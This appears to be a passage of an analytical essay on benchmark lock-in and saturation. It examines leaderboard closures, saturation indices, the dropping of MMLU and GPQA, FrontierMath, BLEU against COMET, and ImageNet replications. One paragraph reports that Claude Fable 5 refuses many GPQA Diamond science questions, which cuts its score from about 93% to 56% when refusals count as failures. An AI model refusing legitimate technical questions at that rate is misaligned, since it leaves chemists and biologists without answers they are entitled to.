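*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects to private benchmarks in general because one owner controls access, updates and scoring. It proposes sharing that control among a network of reviewers. Arena has considerable power over scoring. In September and October 2026 it redefined two of the scores in its ranking of AI agents, and many models changed position after the second change. Arena publicly gave sensible reasons for both changes, but developers and readers had no vote.

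### When a ranking site closes

In 2025 the owners of several well-known sites shut them down, which gives some indication of how much users depended on them. Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard after its staff could not reproduce published scores, tested more than 11,000 models under identical conditions, and retired the site in March 2025. An employee who posts as burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena as "the first port of call" and listed specialised leaderboards for tasks such as image understanding and agents. He thought it healthier for many groups to share the work than for everyone to rely on one company.

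One user replied that the remaining sites covered only the big companies' models and that small developers could no longer compare their own. This is one person's complaint, but Arena's current rules support it, as they admit only foundation models from their original developers. Someone who adapted an existing model at home could enter it on the old leaderboard but cannot enter it on Arena. Hugging Face has since introduced a more decentralized system, in which each benchmark can host its own leaderboard and collect results from the pages where developers publish their models (Dominguez, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*).

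Meta closed Papers With Code, the catalogue that Koch and colleagues used to study dataset use, in July 2025. It had 1,500 leaderboards and more than 1,000 tasks, according to Coursera. The old data are still public, but Codesota, a company that hopes to succeed the site, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that the address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers without the leaderboards. Researchers also lost other services, such as warnings about withdrawn datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) shows one such warning on the catalogue's page for Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that its makers had withdrawn for offensive content.

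Several replacements have appeared. In June 2026 Niels Rogge of Hugging Face presented a revival that uses AI agents to extract results from papers, though he was still checking the results himself and had covered only prominent papers. The Allen Institute for AI closed a third site, announcing on its *Leaderboards* page that it would accept no new submissions after April 2025.

Nobody seems to have tracked where the users of these sites went. People looking for the best chatbot could move to Arena immediately, while those interested in a particular skill had to find a specialised leaderboard. Almost a year later, researchers who wanted the best published result on any of a thousand tasks still had no replacement of similar breadth, and some presumably went back to searching through papers.

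Both sites closed despite their large audiences. Papers With Code recovered slowly, which suggests that a broad catalogue is hard to rebuild, because contributors gain little from adding results before readers arrive. Demand may also have been modest, since the data were free and a laboratory that badly needed the leaderboards could have funded a copy much sooner.

### How much competition Arena faces

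The closest test of whether a newcomer can challenge Arena is Yupp, a voting site that raised $33 million, offered 800 models and signed up 1.3 million users, but still shut down. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching* reports that the founders had not found enough demand, partly because AI models had improved so quickly. Arena's head start may have contributed to Yupp's failure, but many new companies fail without facing an established rival.

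Other evaluators do not rely on public votes. Epoch AI runs many tests itself and combines results from different benchmarks on one scale. Artificial Analysis, another independent testing company, publishes its own indices. In September 2026 it launched one that measures how well AI agents find and fix software vulnerabilities, with IBM, NVIDIA and two smaller companies as partners (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A competitor to either company needs money, access to the models and a reputation for careful testing, but it does not have to recruit thousands of voters.

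These indices compete with Arena for readers who want one overall ranking. They mostly measure whether a model completes a task correctly, while Arena's main ranking measures which answers people prefer, so they do not replace its votes. Several of the indices are respected, but they may not be equally influential, since it is unknown how readers divide their attention.

Arena has a strong position in ranking by public vote, but on present evidence its lead looks open to challenge. Readers can consult several rankings for free, and developers can appear on all of them. Arena's customers pay for what they use, as Constantin notes, so they can cut their spending without waiting for a subscription to end.

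The best argument for lock-in is that developers with a grievance have stayed. Singh and colleagues asked for reforms and did not propose abandoning the site. A developer that left on its own would lose its place in a ranking that customers read, and the ranking would hardly suffer. The leading companies' models still appear there, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* shows that Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. But developers give up little by staying, and people also ask for reforms when they think a site is worth repairing. The case for lock-in would be much stronger if developers and visitors had ignored a voting site with demonstrably better ratings. Yupp might have been one, but there seems to be no published comparison of its ratings with Arena's.

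## Saturation, and whether saturated benchmarks stay in use

A saturated benchmark can no longer separate the best models, so its usefulness is a weaker explanation for why developers keep reporting it. If they report it for years after it saturates, they must have some other reason, and lock-in is one possibility. Lock-in is unlikely if developers drop the benchmark one by one soon after it saturates.

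### When a benchmark counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score models can reach on the test. If the scores are close together but far from that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Five models that all score about 40% may share a weakness, and a better model could open up a gap again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ clearly from each other. Ott and colleagues described such plateaus in 2022 but gave no numerical criterion.

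Akhtar and colleagues supply one, a saturation index. It compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, and divides the gap by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{m}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the sample size. The index $S$ is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. A value below 0.01 counts as very low saturation, below 0.3 as low, below 0.7 as moderate, below 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high.

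Normally $m$ would be the number of questions, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues use $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the results. A benchmark with 1,000 questions then counts as if it had about 32. Suppose the best model on such a benchmark scores 95% and the fifth best scores 92%.

| Sample size used | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
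| $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | High |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | Very low |

The same scores on the same test fall into bins near opposite ends of the scale. A conventional significance test, which requires $R$ above 1.96, would treat the two models as different.

The bins also work poorly with the full number of questions. Five equally good models would still get slightly different scores by luck. If their errors were independent, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores would average about 1.6 standard errors, giving an index of about 0.07, which counts as low saturation. For MATH-500, Akhtar and colleagues list top scores from 98.2% to 99.2%, a difference of five questions, and get an index of 0.92. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index drops to 0.14. "Low saturation" is the wrong label for a test on which the fifth-best model scores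 98% and the difference between it and the best is not statistically significant.

The index also does little to separate saturation from stagnation, because it treats the highest score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like stagnation. GPQA Diamond has an index of 0.80 by their formula, based on a best score of 87.7% and a fifth-best score of 82.9% in their data. They list the test with 564 questions, but with the correct number, 198, the index is 0.88, which is still "high". The best score later rose above 95%, so models still had some room to improve.

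### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, which they drew mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation. They also checked how much the results depend on the settings they chose.

| Change to the method | Rank correlation with the original index | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
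|---|---|---|
| Compare the best model with the third instead of the fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Treat all tests as equally small | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Use the full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |

With the full number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same bin. A larger sample size can only lower the index, so the other 49 all move down. To remain "high" with the full number, a 500-question benchmark needs an index of about 0.98 under the original setting, which few tests are likely to have. The count of 29 would therefore shrink, probably by a lot. The order of the benchmarks is more reliable than the count, because the rank correlations are high. The study is good evidence that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, which scores 0.22, but the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends on a choice of exponent.

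Older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation is 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression with many other characteristics, age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with the saturation index. The association with size is partly a product of the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. Older tests also have more documented faults, such as wrong answers and leaked questions, and the study cannot determine whether age itself or these faults explain the association with age.

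After controlling for benchmark age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant association between saturation and popularity, measured by citations and appearances in developers' reports. A sample of 60 could easily miss a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that heavy use causes benchmarks to saturate.

Many benchmark makers keep their test questions secret to slow this process down. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable protection from secrecy and rejected the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose that none of the four had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy. If one picks four benchmarks at random from a group in which 29 of 60 are saturated, the chance of avoiding all 29 is

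$$\frac{31}{60}\times\frac{30}{59}\times\frac{29}{58}\times\frac{28}{57} \approx 6.5\%.$$

The sample is too small to show whether secrecy helps. Even a perfect record would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold on a simple count.

The study found that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One of its examples is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI in the release tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), so expert design may have delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

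### Which old tests developers stopped reporting

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). GPQA came out that November. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the best MMLU scores from 86.4% for GPT-4 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, by which time several strong models were within four points of each other.

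*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of what happened next, based on the technical reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. The last column of the table adds the GPT-6 Astra release.

| Benchmark | Reports from 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74 of 117 models | 96.0% |
| MMLU | About 11%, with stronger models counting for more | Not reported |
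| GSM8K | 10 of 117 models | Not reported |
| HumanEval | 4 of 117 models | Not reported |

GSM8K and HumanEval had almost fallen out of use by 2025. The evidence on MMLU is less clear. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists it for seven major releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' figure of 11%, especially as they give more weight to strong models. The list may include translated editions of MMLU, which many developers use to test other languages and which are harder for the models. If so, developers dropped the English original earlier than the list suggests.

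Either way, the leading developers stopped reporting MMLU scores. For GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the list has only MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 has a published MMLU score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* cautions that a developer may leave out a test for reasons other than saturation, such as its cost or the company's marketing. These reasons matter less for lock-in than the fact that developers could drop MMLU at different times without first agreeing on a replacement.

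MMLU has lasted longer elsewhere. Lotfi and colleagues chose ten benchmarks that their makers still maintained in 2025, and MMLU was the only one from before 2024. To measure how often developers set new records, Dave and colleagues had to cut off their data for MMLU and GSM8K at the last record, because new scores kept appearing after there was no room left for improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven "known-saturated" tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, with a group that was still active, and found that the saturated ones were disappearing from reports on leading models. As evidence that tests fall out of use once they stop separating models, this is partly circular, because they classified tests as saturated partly on the grounds that stronger successors had replaced them.

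The connection seems looser in their wider data on 158 benchmarks, where use correlated only weakly with how much room for improvement a test had left and with how well it separated models. New, difficult tests lower the correlation because few developers have adopted them yet. But some widely used tests also had little room left. AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, appeared in the reports of 61 models, whose average score was about 89%, weighted toward stronger models.

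GPQA Diamond stayed in wide use despite high scores. By the same calculation, its average score was about 84%, almost the same as HumanEval's 83%, yet developers reported GPQA scores for 74 models and HumanEval scores for only four. One difference is that GPQA scores varied more. The middle 80% covered 24 points, compared with 12 for HumanEval. A developer with a mid-sized model could still learn something from a GPQA score, even if the leading companies could not.

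By spring 2026, GPQA was of little further use to the leading companies. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) praised the benchmark's longevity but called it clearly saturated.

 

Four months later, OpenAI quoted Burnham, the Epoch researcher, in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and the announcement still included a GPQA score. Artificial Analysis (2026) also still had GPQA in its overall index in June. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and the gap between the best and the fifth-best is only about one standard error.

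A few months of extra use is too short to count as lock-in. GPQA is also just one of about 40 results in the announcement, so keeping it did not stop OpenAI from reporting newer tests.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 in fourteen months

Some benchmarks now saturate before many developers have used them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that can take a research mathematician days. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, or three problems out of 48, according to Manifold's prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, along with OpenAI's release tables, report later scores.

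| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | 6.25% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Part of the jump after March came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, only about 30 of the 48 private problems were solvable in March, and the 18 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved were closer to 60% of what was possible than the 38% it scored. Even so, the rise to 97.6% (40 of the 41 remaining private problems) in six months is very fast.

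OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models benefited from leaked answers. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had, although the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved all, or all but one, of those that Epoch AI had kept back. Leaked answers cannot explain that result; the models had become good enough to solve the problems. Tier 4 is therefore better evidence that secrecy does not prevent saturation than the four private benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample.

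Tier 4's difficulty did not make it last either. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, pass on advice from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. Tier 4 met that standard at launch and lasted fourteen months. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* estimates that GLUE remained useful for about two years and MMLU for about four, and concludes that turnover has accelerated. Those two figures alone suggest the opposite, since MMLU is the newer benchmark, but Tier 4's fourteen months and the two years the paper expects for SWE-bench Verified are consistent with the claim.

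Fast turnover makes lock-in less likely. In Arthur's model, a benchmark locks in its users only once it has a large enough lead. Zhu and colleagues found FrontierMath scores for only nine of their 117 models, so users had few old results to lose by switching. A successor was also available. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* selects 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

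An announcement of saturation can depend on how the developer ran the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the lower score as the result with the standard software that every company's models can use. OpenAI said its own software changed two settings to match real use more closely and did not target the puzzles. The higher score may therefore be a better estimate of what customers will get. For comparing companies, however, the test still leaves plenty of room for improvement, since the best model scores 62.7% under common conditions.

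### Reasons to keep a saturated test

A test that cannot rank the best models may still reveal problems in a model. El Filali and Bedar call this non-regression testing and compare it to the routine checks that programmers run after changing their code. If a small model loses 20 points on MMLU after its developer updates the training data, the developer has probably broken something, whether or not MMLU is a good measure of knowledge. An old test works well for this because the developer knows what score to expect.

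Claude Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond show that a saturated benchmark can still be informative. Anthropic's safety system can pass sensitive questions from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% with this fallback on. When it counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a difference of about 75 of the 198 questions. That difference is important to chemists and biologists using the product, and the first score alone would have hidden it, though neither score helps rank the leading models by ability.

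A benchmark that the best models have saturated can still distinguish weaker ones. On a test with 1,000 questions, small models that score 60% and 65% are 2.3 standard errors apart, enough to tell them apart. A developer of small models, or one in a country whose industry is just starting, can therefore have good reason to use MMLU years after OpenAI has lost interest in it. Harder tests may be useless to such a developer if all of its models score close to zero.

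Researchers who study progress over several years need old tests for a different reason. If a model from 2020 and one from 2026 have no test in common, researchers can compare them only indirectly, through models with scores on both old and new tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks what AI services cost for a given quality, collects scores on 64 benchmarks and uses some of these, including a science test from 2018, as anchors to link models. Developers supplied many of the scores on the older anchors, so the links depend partly on what companies choose to publish.

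*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) combines easy and hard tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $b$ for each question. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model whose ability is two units above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 98% at four units and 99.8% at six. Equal steps in ability therefore produce shrinking gains on an old test, so it provides little information about the ability of the newest models. It still measures the ability of older models, which might get nothing right on the hard tests.

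Studies of how a product changes between releases also need unchanged tests. *The Moving Target* (2026) applies the same set of safety and trustworthiness tests to three generations of four families of open models. If the tests had changed too, a difference in scores could have come from either the tests or the models.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. Even then, a few questions can remain informative. Epoch AI mentions a GSM8K problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly answers incorrectly, though it is something of a trick question that people also get wrong.

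These are good reasons to keep running old tests, but most of them do not explain why a company would report those tests when it announces its best model. A developer can check for regressions in private, and a test's usefulness for small models is irrelevant to a flagship. Continuity is a better explanation, because outsiders can extend a series of scores only if someone publishes the new ones, although an independent tester could do that for a handful of models each year.

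Two other motives fit the announcements at least as well. Readers recognise GPQA and rivals publish scores on it, so a developer can add a familiar comparison by running one more test. A developer can also count on a high score on a saturated test, and *GardenBench* (2026) cites several studies which found that developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do well. The wish to look good cannot fully explain the choice of benchmarks, because OpenAI's tables also include Humanity's Last Exam, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%.

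Recognition is a network effect, but a weak one here. Evidence that it locks developers in would be a company that wanted to drop GPQA but could not, perhaps because customers would take the missing score as a sign of weakness. No such case seems to be on record, and the leading developers have already managed without MMLU, which was once at least as familiar.

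## Whether the established measure is worse than its rivals

Every benchmark and metric has faults, so listing a measure's faults does not show that a field would be better off with another. A claim of lock-in needs a comparison with a real alternative, and some reason to think that users could have known the result. Few AI measures have been compared this way. Two that have are BLEU, the usual metric in machine translation since 2002, and ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs. BLEU was clearly worse than its newer rivals, but models ranked in the same order on a deliberately different version of ImageNet as on the original.

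### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU (short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) compares a system's translation with a human one, called the reference. It counts how many of the system's words, and how many of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match, $c$ the length of the system's translation and $r$ the length of the reference, then

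$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r. \end{cases}$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the". The factor $B$ penalizes translations that are too short. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was most likely to get right.

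Suppose the reference is "The meeting was cancelled because the chairman was ill." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, three possible translations score as follows.

| Translation | Matches for 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | $B$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| They called off the meeting because the chairman was sick | 6/10, 4/9, 2/8, 1/7 | 1 | 31.2 |
| The meeting was cancelled because the chairman was fired | 8/9, 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 | 1 | 86.3 |
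| The meeting was cancelled | 4/4, 3/3, 2/2, 1/1 | 0.29 | 28.7 |

The correct paraphrase scores little more than a third as much as the sentence that gives the wrong reason. BLEU treats "sick" and "fired" alike, since neither word is in the reference. The example is a little unfair, because researchers normally compute BLEU over a test set of about a thousand sentences, where lucky and unlucky wordings partly cancel out, but not if one system regularly translates more freely than another.

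### Two decades of BLEU

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 machine translation papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU scores, and 74.3% relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. That last share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the whole decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better. Not counting the papers that introduced them, 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences, and only two appeared in more than two papers.

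Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, repeated the count for 2020 to 2023 and found that 98.8% of 345 papers used BLEU, while 10.4% used COMET, the most popular neural metric. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how good a translation is. It came out only in late 2020, so its share in 2023 alone was probably higher.

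Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how widely BLEU is still used. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (January 2026) describes BLEU as the main metric of virtually all papers "until recently", which suggests that newer metrics have gained ground. It still defends BLEU as a way to spot poor translations and large improvements. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which tests models on two West African languages, reports BLEU alongside two other metrics that compare text directly.

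### BLEU against human judges

The largest comparison of metrics is Microsoft's *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), which collected 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 translation systems. It then measured how often each metric ranked a pair of systems in the same order as the human judges, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Pairs compared | Number | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
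|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Pairs with a significant difference in human ratings | 1,717 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Of those, pairs tested on parliamentary discussions | 78 | 61.5% | 57.7% | 93.6% |

The metric chrF, introduced in 2015, works much like BLEU but compares sequences of characters instead of words. In 1,717 pairs of systems of clearly different quality, BLEU preferred the worse system 203 times. At that rate, a laboratory making 100 such choices would choose wrongly about 12 times with BLEU, compared with three or four times with COMET. Half of BLEU's errors involved a difference of more than 1.3 points, and researchers have traditionally trusted differences of one or two points.

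Unlike Dvorak, who ran the Navy's trial of his own keyboard, these researchers had no obvious stake in the winner. COMET came from another company, Unbabel, and Microsoft's developers had relied on BLEU.

Kocmi and colleagues also tried to find out whether relying on BLEU had led Microsoft to reject good systems. The company's developers normally sent a new model to human judges only if it had raised the BLEU score. In 161 comparisons between successive Microsoft models, BLEU's ranking differed from the judges' once. In 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, which had not been selected using BLEU, its ranking differed about 23 times, against about four for COMET. The researchers conclude that BLEU probably led them to reject models that people would have preferred, though they call this evidence indirect. The comparisons of successive models show that nearly all the improvements selected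 using BLEU were real, but not how many good models were rejected, because human judges never saw those models.

The yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest for metrics. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, the 2022 organisers' report, also has "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. For the contest, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) had experts mark the errors in translations of news, social media posts, online shopping text and chat. Neural metrics agreed with the experts better than BLEU did across these domains, according to Cavalin and colleagues' summary, and they did so again in 2023. Some of the 2022 organisers worked at Unbabel, but their finding matches Microsoft's.

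The organisers have since turned to other problems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) lists their 2024 report as "Are LLMs breaking MT metrics?" *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the subtitle of the 2025 report as "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help".

Neural metrics also have drawbacks. They cover about a hundred of nearly 7,000 languages, and it is hard to tell why they give a particular score. Even a better metric can become misleading once developers optimise for it. For example, a developer can build a neural metric into a translation system, which then produces many candidate translations and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their automatic ranking may favour such systems, and they base the official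 ranking on human judgements instead.

BLEU usually adds up the matches across the whole test set before dividing, so long sentences count for more. Cavalin and colleagues propose the simple fix of scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores. This raised BLEU's correlation with expert ratings from 0.43 to 0.78, still below COMET's 0.92.

Even that improvement is doubtful. As a check, Cavalin and colleagues drew random samples from each test set, scored them in the usual way and averaged the results. This average should almost equal the ordinary BLEU score, but the two correlated at only 0.53, and their means were 0.43 and 0.29. The most likely explanation is that the program computed the ordinary score incorrectly, which would make the old method look worse than it is.

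### The five checks applied to BLEU

Dropping BLEU had disadvantages for researchers. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept it to stay comparable with earlier work and because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from other papers. In 2017, a conference reviewer was suspicious of a paper merely because it reported a rival metric instead of BLEU.

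BLEU scores were much less comparable than they seemed. Marie and colleagues scored the output of one Chinese-to-English system after preparing the text in different routine ways, such as removing capitals or splitting off punctuation. The scores ranged from 36.6 to 39.5, a difference more than large enough to change which of two systems appears better. But a network effect can exist as long as users believe their scores are comparable.

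These increasing returns explain why almost every paper reported BLEU, but not why four out of five papers in 2019 and 2020 reported only BLEU. SacreBLEU, a widely used program for computing BLEU, also computes chrF, so researchers could have added a chrF column with almost no extra work and kept every comparison with older results. Habit and undemanding reviewers better explain why most papers left it out.

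The quality of the alternatives to BLEU depends on the year and the language. In the WMT contests, chrF correlated with human ratings at least as well as BLEU in every year that Kocmi and colleagues reviewed. But in their data it was right in only about one more comparison out of a hundred than BLEU, so before 2020 the field lost little by ignoring it. COMET then offered a large improvement, but only for languages with plenty of text to train on. For other languages, the alternatives are much like BLEU. In the Hausa study, BLEU came closer to the human ranking than a version of chrF did, but the study compared only three systems, so that could easily be luck.

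Users could have known about BLEU's weaknesses since at least 2006, when critics were already complaining that the field relied on it too heavily. The size of the problem was less clear, because the usual way of testing metrics was itself unreliable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that if one system in a contest is far worse than the others, nearly any metric will score it lower, and that alone can produce a high correlation with human ratings. After the Microsoft and WMT results of 2021 and 2022, users could no longer cite this uncertainty as an excuse for relying on BLEU.

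A remedy was also available. Marie and colleagues drew up a four-question checklist for reviewers that began with whether a paper used human evaluation or a metric better than BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their systems' translations so that anyone could score old systems with a new metric without rerunning them. This meant storing some text and using a little computing time for each paper. Nobody has estimated the benefit to research as a whole, but picking the worse system four times instead of twelve probably justifies the extra work.

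In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the long use of BLEU began as second-degree path dependence at most, because BLEU was a sensible choice in 2002 and a much better metric appeared only later. From about 2021, relying on BLEU alone for well-resourced languages looks like third-degree path dependence, a known error that researchers could have corrected easily. This was only partly lock-in, since researchers could report COMET as well without waiting for the rest of the field.

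### ImageNet with new photographs

For ImageNet the question is what would have changed if researchers had used other pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, began with the smallest possible change. They repeated the original procedure with 10,000 new photographs, taking them from the same website and the same period and giving paid workers the same labelling instructions. The models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy, a setback equal to about five years of progress. The new accuracy followed the old one closely:

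$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2.$$

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old photographs would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the gap between them would grow slightly, from 10 points to 11.1. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test. If they had, later models should have lost the most, because they would have benefited from more years of tuning, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were somewhat harder.

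The order of the models barely changed. The best model on the old test came third on the new one and the fourth-best came first, but both scored 72.2%.

New photographs of the same kinds of object are a mild test. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set out to build a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. It has 1,000 categories, none of them from ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. A program chose the pictures from the web by their captions, and no person checked the labels. They then took nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet onwards, and trained each from scratch. To avoid steering the result towards the ranking they expected, they decided in advance how to adjust the training settings and gave every design the same budget.

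The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their improvements relative to AlexNet also matched, with a correlation of 0.99. The best design reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, as one would expect from messier labels. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that the field could have recognised the same advances if it had competed on ImageNot since 2012.

Keeping ImageNet therefore does little harm when researchers are choosing between network designs. A researcher who switched to the rival test would pick the same design, and the effort of switching would be wasted. This looks like first-degree path dependence, in which past events determined which pictures everyone used but did no harm. ImageNet was even better for one purpose, since networks that had learned from its cleaner pictures were better at recognising the objects in another dataset after a little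 retraining.

The result is limited because the nine designs are milestones from about a decade of research, and most are easy to tell apart. Researchers usually compare close competitors, for which label errors matter much more. *The Benchmark Lottery* cites an estimate that 6% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers generally use for testing. The set has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, so about 3,000 labels would be wrong, while two models half a percentage point apart in accuracy differ by only 250 correct answers. According to *The Benchmark Lottery*, correcting the labels did change the order, especially among models with similar scores.

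Many other labels are arbitrary. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. The ImageNet contest allowed each model five guesses per picture to reduce this problem, but five are not always enough. In their example, a picture shows a dog sitting in a street. A model that guesses three breeds of dog, a mailbox and a street sign may describe the scene well but still get no credit, if the official label is a fourth breed.

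Researchers also developed most of the nine designs with ImageNet in mind and dropped ideas that did badly on it. Some of those ideas might have done well on ImageNot, just as some of the translation models that Microsoft rejected might have pleased human judges. Retraining the nine designs doesn't show what researchers would have pursued under a different test.

The agreement also weakens as images become less like ordinary photographs. *LOVM* (2023) tried to predict how models that connect pictures with text would rank on many datasets. The true order changed from one dataset to the next, so a single ranking by ImageNet score could not match it on all of them. Someone choosing a model for an unusual kind of image should therefore test it on that kind of image.

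### Language-model rankings agree less

Hardt's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says it is unclear why benchmarks should give valid rankings at all, given how heavily researchers reuse them. Without an explanation, there is little reason to assume that other benchmarks will give valid rankings as ImageNet has, and so far those for language models do not seem to.

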